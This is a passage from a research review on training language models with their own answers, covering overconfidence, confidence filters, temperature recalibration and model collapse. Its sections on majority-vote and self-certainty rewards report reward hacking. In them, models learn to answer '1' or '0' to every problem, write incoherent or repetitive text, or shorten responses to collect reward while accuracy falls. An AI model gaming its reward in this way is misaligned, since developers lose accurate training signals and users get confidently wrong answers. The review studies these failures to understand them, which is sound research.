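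Stable entropy in the written answers did not keep the model calibrated on the exam questions. The version with one pass and exact sampling ended underconfident, with a drift of −0.073. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more confident when it fits tokens that already have high probability, and less confident when it fits tokens with low probability. By this explanation, one pass with top-p sampling happened to nearly balance the two effects, with a drift of −0.017. The explanation fits all of their results, but they proposed it after seeing them. They had set out to test whether calibration fails before accuracy does, and only one of the three runs supported that.

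### Keeping the confident half

In one version of the loop, each model trained on the half of its answers it was most confident in. The matched control trained on a random half for the same number of steps.

| Training data in each round | Runs | Drift | AUROC | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3 | +0.049 | 0.704 | 79.5% |
| Random half | 3 | −0.003 | 0.721 | 88.1% |
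| Confident half | 1 | +0.046 | 0.725 | 83.0% |

In the control, training on half as much data was enough to remove the drift, but choosing that half by confidence brought nearly all of it back. A developer who compared the filter only with the unfiltered loop would miss this. They would find about the same overconfidence and a slightly better ranking, and might reasonably keep the filter.

The evidence for this is weak. The filtered version ran only once, and its drift is a little more than two standard deviations above the average of the control runs. A second run might have been much closer to the control. The drift is in the direction that the algebra of selection predicts, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't tell us how large the effect is.

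The test also gives no sign that filtering damages the ranking, since AUROC was practically the same for the confident half and the random half. The drift would do more harm in a pipeline with a fixed threshold than in this one, which always keeps half of the answers. Sumit and colleagues do not report the two figures that would best show whether the filter was getting worse: accuracy in the most confident fifth for the filtered run, and how many of the kept answers were wrong in each round.

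The result is consistent with the theorem of Fu and colleagues that filtering by internal confidence can prevent collapse. In their setup, a fixed scorer chooses among several candidates, so it can replace a bad answer with a better one. In the experiment, the current model scored one answer per question, and the filter could only drop the question. The definition of failure also differs. A model can avoid collapse by keeping its accuracy and variety, yet still become far too confident in its wrong answers. The filtered model's accuracy was 0.562 after five rounds, so it had not collapsed.

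The experiment is evidence against assuming that a filter that prevents collapse also keeps confidence trustworthy. The obvious next test would keep the original model as the scorer, let it choose among several candidates, and measure drift. Sumit and colleagues list every version they ran, and this test is not among them.

### What the remedies do

Several of the other versions were remedies that researchers had proposed against collapse or overconfidence:

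- Truncated cross-entropy skips every token that already has a probability above 0.9.
- An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out.
- Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\gamma = 2$, a token at 90% gets a weight of 0.01 and a token at 50% gets 0.25.
- Sampling two exact answers per question gives the model two targets, which may disagree.
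- Reference mixing replaces half of the model's answers with the dataset's own correct ones.

The table gives the state of the model after five rounds, averaged over three runs. The ECE column uses the temperature fitted before training.

| Version of the loop | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy in the most confident fifth | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 | 0.090 |
| Random half | −0.003 | 0.721 | 0.817 | 0.083 |
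| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.091 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.092 |
| Entropy bonus | +0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 | 0.080 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.147 |
| Two exact answers | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 | 0.112 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.192 |

None of the methods reduced accuracy much; it stayed between 0.563 and 0.569. The model started out calibrated and stayed close to that with truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and the single pass, but none of these clearly improved AUROC. Focal loss and two exact answers improved AUROC but left the model underconfident.

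Tracking only average confidence can miss a loss of accuracy among a model's most confident answers. Training on a random half of the model's own answers left average confidence almost exactly where it should be, but accuracy in the most confident fifth fell from 86.7% to 81.7%.

Reference mixing, the standard defence against collapse, is the worst of these remedies when measured from the calibrated start. It gives the largest improvement in ordinary ECE, 0.072, but most of that comes from softening a model that started out far too confident. It did protect the top of the ranking, as one might hope from a method that supplies correct answers.

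These differences are small, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The researchers also can't distinguish the effect of focal loss from the effect of training less, because the AUROC with focal loss was only 0.022 higher than with the random half. All the results come from one small model and one way of measuring its confidence.

### Repeated revision without retraining

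A model can become overconfident by reworking its own answers, even without training on them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Over several rounds, each model wrote feedback on its own answer and then used the feedback to revise it. The researchers computed confidence from token probabilities.

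They report that ECE rose over the rounds, and that by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. The prompting versions don't test the same loop as Sumit and colleagues' experiment, because the parameters never change and no selector decides which answers to keep. The prompt includes the model's previous answer, and that alone may raise the probability that the model repeats it. Kim and Kang's experiment, which placed different prompts before the same answer, shows how large such an effect can be.

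Falling accuracy may also explain part of the rise in ECE. Llama's accuracy dropped over the rounds of plain revision, and ECE goes up when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same. Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results how much the ranking suffered overall.

They also tried versions of both models fine-tuned on the same correction dataset from earlier work. Fine-tuning lowered ECE for Llama and raised it for the DeepSeek model. Neither model had selected the dataset, so we can learn little about selection from this comparison either.

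Huang and colleagues give contradictory advice on when to recalibrate. They compare calibrating once before the revisions, once after them, and after every round. In the abstract, they call calibrating after every round the most effective schedule. In the results and conclusion, they report the lowest ECE from calibrating once at the end and describe the ECE from calibrating every round as relatively high. The detailed results should carry more weight than the abstract, but the gap between these two schedules is puzzling because both end with a calibration step. The researchers suggest that alternating calibration with revisions dilutes its effect.

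### Supervised and reinforcement training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute overconfidence to the training method. They argue that supervised fine-tuning produces calibrated models because it matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any answer with even a slight advantage in reward, until the model is nearly certain of it.

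Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For maths and trivia, it was a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Both measures are forms of computed confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
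| Before further training | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training was clearly better. GRPO left AUROC unchanged and slightly lowered ECE, while DPO lowered both. Xie and colleagues write in the abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but the table doesn't support this for GRPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that supervised training can repair such a model than that more reinforcement learning makes it worse.

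It is also weak evidence about self-training, because the supervised data contained correct labels. For the maths and trivia questions, the model wrote the answers and the researchers kept those that matched the answer key. They also trained the model to judge its own answers, using a mixture of right and wrong ones labelled as such. An unlabelled loop lacks this information about which answers are correct. Sumit and colleagues studied a loop that also used supervised fine-tuning, and its model became more overconfident. Matching the frequencies in the training data produces calibration only if those frequencies come from the world rather than from the model's own answers.

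Training the model on its own answers worked well here as long as the answer key was used to select them. Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the benchmark instead lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, probably because their style differs from the model's.

Even a filter based on correctness can worsen a model's calibration if it also determines which confidence targets the model sees. Wang and colleagues studied models that state their confidence and found that supervised training before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination. When they trained the confidence statements only on correct responses, calibration got worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the small model Gemma 3 4B was trained to state a confidence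 that reflected how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. A filter kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct and dropped the other 893, which included nearly all of the 5% targets. This made writing 95% for every question the model's best strategy.

### What a temperature can repair

Adjusting a single temperature parameter can undo the general rise in confidence. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the current model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the calibrated original. This requires labels only once, to calibrate the original model.

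| Loop after five rounds | ECE, original temperature | ECE, matched entropy | ECE, new temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.7B | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Focal loss, 1.7B | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Half reference answers, 1.7B | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Reference answers only, 8B (one run) | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Matching came within 0.010 of the labelled temperature for every version of the 1.7B loop except label smoothing, which trains on softened targets. It mainly helped loops that had drifted a long way. The standard loop had almost nothing to gain because the old temperature still worked about as well as a new one. Focal loss followed by matching gave the best combination in the study, with a much lower ECE than before and an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.699 for the standard loop after matching.

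The AUROC values changed slightly because a temperature can change how answers rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and another has 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. The model is more confident on the first question, but at a temperature of 0.5, its confidence becomes 0.60 on the first and 0.78 on the second. Such swaps depend only on the probabilities, not on which answers are right, so there's no reason to expect them to repair a ranking.

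Matching the original model's entropy also assumes that accuracy has stayed about the same. If a loop raised accuracy from 57% to 70%, a temperature that restored the original entropy would leave the model roughly 13 points underconfident. If accuracy fell, the model would stay overconfident. Accuracy hardly changed in these experiments, so they were a favourable test of this method.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, examined this problem in the method that Sumit and colleagues adapted. They observe that a model is usually well calibrated after pre-training and overconfident after later training, so they choose a temperature that brings the later model's probabilities close to the pre-trained model's, without using labels. This goes wrong when the two models give different answers, because the pre-trained model's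 probabilities describe its own accuracy, not the later model's. If the pre-trained model gives the later model's answer less than an equal share of the probability, the best match on that question is an infinite temperature.

Their remedy is to use only the questions on which the two models agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this cut average ECE across the 57 subjects of MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly lower than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted on labels. In a self-training loop, a drop in agreement between the current model and the original would give some warning that the original is no longer a good reference.

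Some apparent damage to a model's ranking of its answers comes only from confidence scores crowding near 0 and 1. Before any self-training, Qwen3-1.7B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 test questions. Rounding would make many of these answers tie, although they can still be ranked by their exact log-probabilities. Xie and colleagues show that when scores crowd this way, adjusting a confidence threshold has little effect. Their model looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a chosen value. Raising that value from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few had confidence between those values. After supervised training with labels, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. Applying a temperature to the exact scores could probably have restored much of the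 threshold's control over lookups, since it spreads out scores close to 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling cannot remove the eight extra mistakes from the most confident fifth in the standard loop, because it rescales all the scores in the same way and cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident right answer. If a model writes 95% after every answer, its scores contain no information for telling the two apart. Separating them again requires information from outside the scores, such as labels for some of the confident answers, or a change to the training itself.

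## Whether the loop levels off, reverses or collapses

The small model that Sumit and colleagues trained changed only slightly over five rounds. Such changes could die out or add up until the model is useless, and five rounds are too few to tell which. A normal distribution is simple enough that we can calculate how selection changes it over any number of rounds.

### A distribution that keeps its most probable half

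A simple example of the loop starts with a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each round consists of drawing a very large sample from the current distribution, keeping the half of the values nearest the mean, and fitting a new normal distribution to them. Values nearest the mean have the highest probability density, so this is equivalent to a model keeping the half of its outputs in which it is most confident.

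Half of a normal distribution lies within $c = 0.674$ standard deviations of its mean. The variance of that half, as a share of the whole, is

$$1 - \frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{0.5} = 0.143$$

where $\varphi(c) = 0.318$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $c$. The variance therefore falls to about 14% of its value each round, and after three rounds 0.3% is left. A milder filter only slows the decline. Keeping the nearest 90% leaves 62% of the variance per round, and keeping 99% leaves 92%.

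Repeated fitting without selection also loses variance, but far more slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies a normal distribution with a known mean that is refitted each round to a fixed number of its own samples. As the rounds continue, the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1, but the average across runs stays correct because the variance grows enormously in a few of them. With 200 samples per round, a typical run loses about 0.5% of its variance each round, so it needs almost 400 rounds to lose what the selector removes in one.

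Larger samples help against this second kind of loss. In an example where the model estimates a mean, Xu and colleagues show that doubling the sample every round keeps the final squared error at twice that of the first fit. Larger samples don't help against selection, because the 14% figure is already for an unlimited sample.

Two changes to the pipeline slow the loss of variance. The developer can keep all earlier data, including the original sample, and refit to the whole pool. Alternatively, the developer can fix the cut-off in round 1, keeping every later value within 0.674 of zero instead of always keeping the nearest half. The table gives the share of the original variance that remains.

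| Round | Nearest half, new data only | Nearest half, all data kept | Fixed cut-off, new data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 22.8% | 6.6% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 13.6% | 5.2% |

A pipeline that keeps all data takes 100 rounds to lose as much variance as the first pipeline loses in two. With a fixed cut-off, the loss of variance slows because fewer values remain for the filter to reject. By the tenth round, it rejects fewer than 1% of the values.

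A model can lose variance without losing accuracy. If it starts out 60% sure of the right answer, it gets better as the alternatives disappear. The calculation gives the rate at which they disappear, but whether their loss improves accuracy depends on where the distribution was centred at the start.

### When old data are kept

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a more general result. Their selector keeps a fixed share of the generated samples, the ones nearest a fixed target, and adds them to a pool that still contains all earlier data. The mean of the pool moves to the target and its variance goes to zero, at a rate of at least

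$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t) = O(t^{-\psi})$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t)$ is the total variance after $t$ rounds. In one dimension, $\psi$ is a lower bound on $1 - b - a^2$. Here $b$ is the variance of the kept samples as a share of the current variance, and $a$ is the distance between their mean and the current mean, in standard deviations. In the calculation above, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.143, so the variance falls roughly as $t^{-0.86}$, and doubling the number of rounds leaves about 55% of it.

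Keeping old data is a standard protection against collapse, and it works very well without selection. Qiao and colleagues restate an earlier result that a pool growing by 200 unselected samples per round keeps, on average, about 99% of its variance forever. The theorem therefore shows that selection can undo this protection, but it assumes that the pool starts near the target. If the target is far away, the kept samples all lie on one side of the mean, $a^2$ is large, and the pool can become more varied for a while.

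Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators for ten rounds, generating four times as many images as they kept. They gave the selectors reference sets that over-represented some kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, a selector that kept the images nearest the centre of its reference set did worse than random selection. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 116, against 106 for random selection. Its recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover, was 0.35 against 0.48. On photographs of faces, the same selector beat random selection on both measures, possibly because faces resemble each other enough that even a skewed reference set is informative. A reference that combined information from all ten holders of real data did best on CIFAR-10, with a distance of 71.

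The target in these experiments is a biased reference rather than the model's confidence. The motivating case is something like a hospital that keeps the synthetic records most similar to its own patients. Applying the theorem to confidence requires assuming that a model's most probable output acts as a fixed target. That is roughly true if a frozen model does the scoring, but if the scorer is updated, its most probable output can move. A language model also has a different most probable output for every question. The theorem makes it doubtful that storing old data would rescue a confidence filter, but it doesn't settle the question.

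Adding fresh outside data every round stops the decline. In the normal example, if half of each round's data are new draws from the original distribution and half are selected values, the variance settles at 54% of its original value. If only a tenth are new draws, it settles at 11%.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a stability condition of this kind for models whose outputs return to them through the internet. In each round, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels $k$, and the next model trains on everything so far. The researchers track one statistic, such as how often the labels describe female health workers as nurses. If a model's labels never differ from its training data by more than $\delta$ on this statistic, then

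$$\text{total bias} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds there are. The limit is $2\delta$ if people and the model label equally many examples, and $10\delta$ if the model labels nine out of ten. With no human labels there is no limit. Taori and Hashimoto call a small $\delta$ "consistent calibration". The term refers to outputs that match the training data, not to confidence that matches accuracy.

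How a model turns probabilities into labels has a large effect on $\delta$. For example, a dataset might contain photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, with two-thirds labelled nurses and nothing in the pictures to show which label is right. A model that samples its labels will also call two-thirds of them nurses, while one that always gives the most probable label will call them all nurses. If the second model labels as many pictures as people do, the share of nurses in the data climbs towards five-sixths. Majority voting has the same effect, since it turns an answer with 60% of the votes into the label for every sample. Taori and Hashimoto found that toxicity and repetition grew much less when language models sampled their text than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

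The bound doesn't directly apply to a confidence filter, because it assumes that the inputs come from the same distribution every round and only the labels change. A filter also changes which inputs get into the data.

### Why sharpening alone would level off

For majority-vote rewards, He and colleagues extend their one-round formula into a theorem about many rounds. The theorem assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes and that every update makes this answer more likely. The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\lambda}$ per round, where $\lambda$ is again the penalty strength. The final model gives only responses that end in the original majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition.

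The rate is best read as applying only to rounds that reach the optimum. Real training moves only partway there each round, and a probability that rises every round can still level off below 1. The first assumption also rules out the model changing its answer, but He and colleagues saw this happen on three of the 25 problems they trained on one at a time.

If the model's answers to each question sharpened separately, accuracy would level off at that of the first majority vote rather than collapse. For example, a model whose samples are right 50% of the time, but whose majority answers are right on 60% of the questions, would end up at 60% and answer the other 40% wrongly with full confidence.

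In long training runs, however, accuracy eventually falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on three other problem sets. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers, or better. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is known as reward hacking.

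The experiments covered five intrinsic rewards, all based on the model's computed confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples per question. The model eventually degraded under nearly every setting. With the most stable choices combined, it trained for about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before it collapsed.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

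- Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, degraded slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. At 0.9 per token, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003.
- Two rewards based on average entropy or log-probability per token led to repetition. If a response has 50 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.70, adding 150 repeated tokens at 0.99 raises the mean to 0.91.

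RLSC uses the second of these as its reward. Li and colleagues reported large gains from it after 10 or 20 steps, which may have been too early to see the responses shrink.

### How a model learns to agree with itself

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the collapse under majority voting. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three others. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority answer to the same problem.

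At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as the original, whichever set it had trained on. On two of the training sets, this roughly matched the accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, it reached about 75% of such a model's final accuracy. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse.

With 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. Accuracy therefore peaked around the middle of the first pass, before the model had trained on most of the problems. Training can't have reinforced the model's mistakes on problems it had not yet seen, so the damage must have spread from one problem to another.

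When accuracy fell, the reward and the distance from the original model suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the training task. The reward compares the model's answers to the same problem with each other, so always answering "1" earns the maximum reward.

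The reward also suggests how a model might collapse to a default answer. Suppose that on a hard problem, 3 of the 32 samples give the right answer, 4 give "1", and the other 25 are spread over answers that each occur once or twice. The vote goes to "1". Different mistakes may win on other hard problems, but small round numbers are common guesses and will win more often than any other particular mistake. Each win makes "1" slightly more likely on every problem, which helps it win later votes. Wilson and colleagues expected errors to stop cancelling out when many of them push the model in the same direction, as they would with a default answer. This account is an inference, but it would explain why the collapse is sudden and why it comes sooner on hard problems, where the votes are split.

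*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same outcome for Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science problems. The model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its samples agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

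In these cases the model could still reason and had lost only the link between its reasoning and its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) provides more evidence for this. After majority-vote training on mathematics collapsed, maths scores were much lower, but coding and general-knowledge scores were about the same as before. After a collapse under self-certainty or entropy rewards, the coding and general-knowledge scores fell too. Those rewards act on every token, including the reasoning, while a majority vote depends only on the final answer. Voting can still cause wider damage, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, where the model no longer wrote coherent text.

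### Fixed labels, easy questions and hard ones

Shafayat and colleagues changed the source of the labels and the choice of problems, and both affected the outcome.

| Training problems | Model that supplies the majority labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 12,000 problems | Current model | Matches training on correct answers, collapses after more than two passes |
| DAPO, 17,398 problems | Current model | Peaks at 400–600 steps, then collapses |
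| DAPO, 17,398 problems | Original model, frozen | Stays stable, about as accurate as the previous run at its best |
| DAPO, easiest third | Current model | No collapse in three passes |
| AIME 2024, 30 problems | Current model | Levels off quickly |

The frozen labels are the most informative test because only the selector differs, while the problems and training method stay the same. Labels made before training began don't reward a model for learning to answer "1" by default. They contain all of the original model's mistakes, yet the model did about as well with them as with updated labels, which had made training unstable. This result supports keeping the selector fixed, as does Fu and colleagues' theorem about a fixed scorer, although the two methods differ in how they select.

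Training on easy problems avoided the earlier collapse, even though the current model supplied the labels. Shafayat and colleagues chose the easiest third of DAPO either by using the correct answers or by keeping the problems on which the original model's samples agreed most, which needs no correct answers. The model made three passes over this third, which take about as many steps as one pass over all of DAPO, so it trained well past the point where it had collapsed before. Its accuracy on the test sets was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers.

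The second selection method is itself a confidence filter, and it is probably the best evidence in this literature that such a filter can stabilise a loop. The original model applied the filter once, before training, so the filter could not drift. It also worked for another model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which collapsed when trained on the full set but not when trained on the subset the smaller model chose.

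Training may have stayed stable because the model stopped changing before it could find the default answer. On the easy problems, agreement quickly came close to 100% and then stayed around 90%, and unanimous votes produce no update. Shafayat and colleagues accept that a longer run might still collapse.

Their other remedy is to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with their correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on all the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to find the stopping point. Early stopping keeps the gains made up to that point but can't extend them.

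R-Zero, a system that Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, instead favors problems on which the model is unsure. One copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. According to He and colleagues, the writer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and the solver trains on its own majority answers as pseudo-labels. The solver has the most to learn from these problems because about half of its samples earn a reward, but its majority answer is also easily wrong. In the R-Zero paper, the share of correct pseudo-labels, judged against GPT-4o's answers, fell from about 79% in the first round to about 63% in the third.

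This fall could happen even if the solver didn't get worse, because the writer learns to produce harder problems. Separating the effect of harder problems from that of a weaker solver would require testing the solvers from all three rounds on the same problems. The cause makes little difference to the next round of training, though, because more than a third of the labels are wrong in either case.

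### Why small datasets escape

He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 problems to 16,384, each time for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

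In these runs the model saw each problem 600 times when there were 32 problems, about 38 times when there were 512, and about once when there were 16,384. Repetition therefore doesn't cause the collapse and, if anything, protects the model, because with few problems the samples soon agree on every one and the updates stop. Another possible reason, suggested by He and colleagues, is that the model can memorise 32 separate answers through small local changes, while a stream of different problems rewards a change that works for all of them. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as large with 512.

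Test-time training, in which the developer trains the model without labels on the problems it has to answer, uses this protection. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of a 2023 mathematics competition, accuracy rose on those problems and on a second competition without a collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' run on 30 problems, accuracy stayed high even though, for nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same response on each attempt, as the sharpening theorem predicts. The gain over taking the original model's majority vote was modest.

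Training on small datasets stayed stable even when most of the labels were wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. One or two of the 32 majority answers were right at a few early training steps, but none were after 100 steps. The model became certain of its wrong answers to these problems, but its accuracy on two other competitions rose.

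Training on these problems may have made the model more decisive in general, which helps wherever its most probable answer is right. It may also have taught the model to format its answers properly. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that even random rewards raised the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, so a gain on other problems doesn't show that the majority labels carried useful information. A run on the same 32 problems with random rewards would help separate these explanations.

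Every label was wrong by the end of the experiment, which makes it a failure for a pipeline that has to label its training problems correctly but a success for a developer who only wants better scores elsewhere. Studies that measure only held-out accuracy don't show whether the training labels were correct.

### How long a model lasts

The starting model affects the outcome as much as the data do. He et al. gave four models the same majority-vote training and tracked reward accuracy, the share of samples that got the same reward as they would have if checked against the correct answer. Reward accuracy had collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without further training. For a fine-tuned version, it improved at first and collapsed later. It was close to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a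 much larger model's worked solutions.

The evidence suggests that collapse is the usual result for base models trained on thousands of varied problems with labels they keep updating. He et al. go further and conclude that collapse is inevitable and that models differ only in when it happens. But the last of these four runs did not collapse during the observed period, and it might or might not have done so in a longer run.

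The time a model takes to collapse can be measured by its Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. A developer could therefore train candidate models briefly until they collapse, then use the results to choose one for a longer run. With settings that speed up the collapse, the seven models lasted 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Testing them all took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on correct answers.

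The correlation is based on only seven models, which fall into two groups, one that fails within about 20 steps and one that lasts more than 100. Much of the correlation could come from the gap between these groups, which would make the measure less useful for choosing between two strong models.

He and colleagues also present the measure as one that needs no correct answers. That is true of the training, but the measure is defined using reward accuracy, which compares the model's rewards with the true ones. Agreement among samples can be calculated without correct answers, but it is a poor substitute. It rises towards 100% when a model collapses, but it also reached about 90% on the easy problems in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy held up.

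## Whether the findings hold for confidence stated in words

Nearly all the training loops in the earlier sections used computed confidence. But many developers work with closed models that return only text, and the cheapest score they can get is a number the model writes. That number can rank answers well. In the September 2026 trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence written alongside the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, respectively.

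A confidence score that a model writes as a number is part of its output, so training can change it like any other text. The score also often takes too few distinct values for a threshold to work well.

### Thresholds and ties

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions before any fine-tuning, but got only 57.2% of them right. A selector with a high confidence threshold would keep almost every answer. A selector that keeps the most confident half would have to choose among hundreds of tied answers at random or by file order.

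*Cheap When Confident* measures the same problem in two models that read images as well as text, Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B. Both got 67% to 69% of a set of geometry problems right. Of Pixtral's answers, 63% shared its highest confidence value, so a threshold at that value keeps 63% of the answers and a threshold just above it keeps none. No threshold raised the accuracy of the kept answers above 75%. Claude's confidence was more useful. Its most confident 60% of answers were 80% correct, and its most confident 40% were 86% correct. The models probably stated these confidence values themselves, since Claude's interface has generally not returned token probabilities. But the values could instead measure agreement among a few samples, which would also produce many ties.

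### The wording of the request

Meyer and colleagues kept each model's answers fixed and asked again for its confidence, using two other prompts. One asked how likely the answer was to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked how likely it was to be wrong, and the researchers subtracted the reply from 1. Compared with the original second prompt, the scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the scores for 4.0% to 9.1% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

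With 99 questions, a change of wording could move four to nine answers across the threshold. DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors, so as many answers could move as there were errors to catch. No wording was best for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927, though with so few errors these differences could easily be chance.

Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about people's lives, each with its own confidence. Average confidence was 0.919 for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for the five it contradicted. That gap is about as large as the average shift the paraphrase caused on the trivia questions.

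Like stated confidence, token-probability scores depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang found much larger shifts in these scores when they changed the text before a fixed answer. With either measure, a team that tunes a threshold for one prompt should tune it again after rewording the prompt.

### What shapes the number

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence back to training data, using models whose training data are public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score and the model's reply. They estimated a text's influence by measuring how similar the gradient from training on that text was to the gradient from training on the model's own answer and confidence.

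They then compared every text about the question's subject with every generic text about confidence. The text about the subject had more influence in only 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, an open model, and in 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers did not retrain a model without the influential texts, and they acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly. The result for OLMo2-13B also barely changed when they left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it may mean that the method mostly measures the influence of the prompt. If generic phrases do shape stated confidence, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples that all end in "95%" could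 raise it on unrelated questions.

Training can certainly target the number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model with a loss that depends only on the probabilities $q_i$ of writing each confidence value $i$ from 0 to $N$, and on whether the answer was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$):

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

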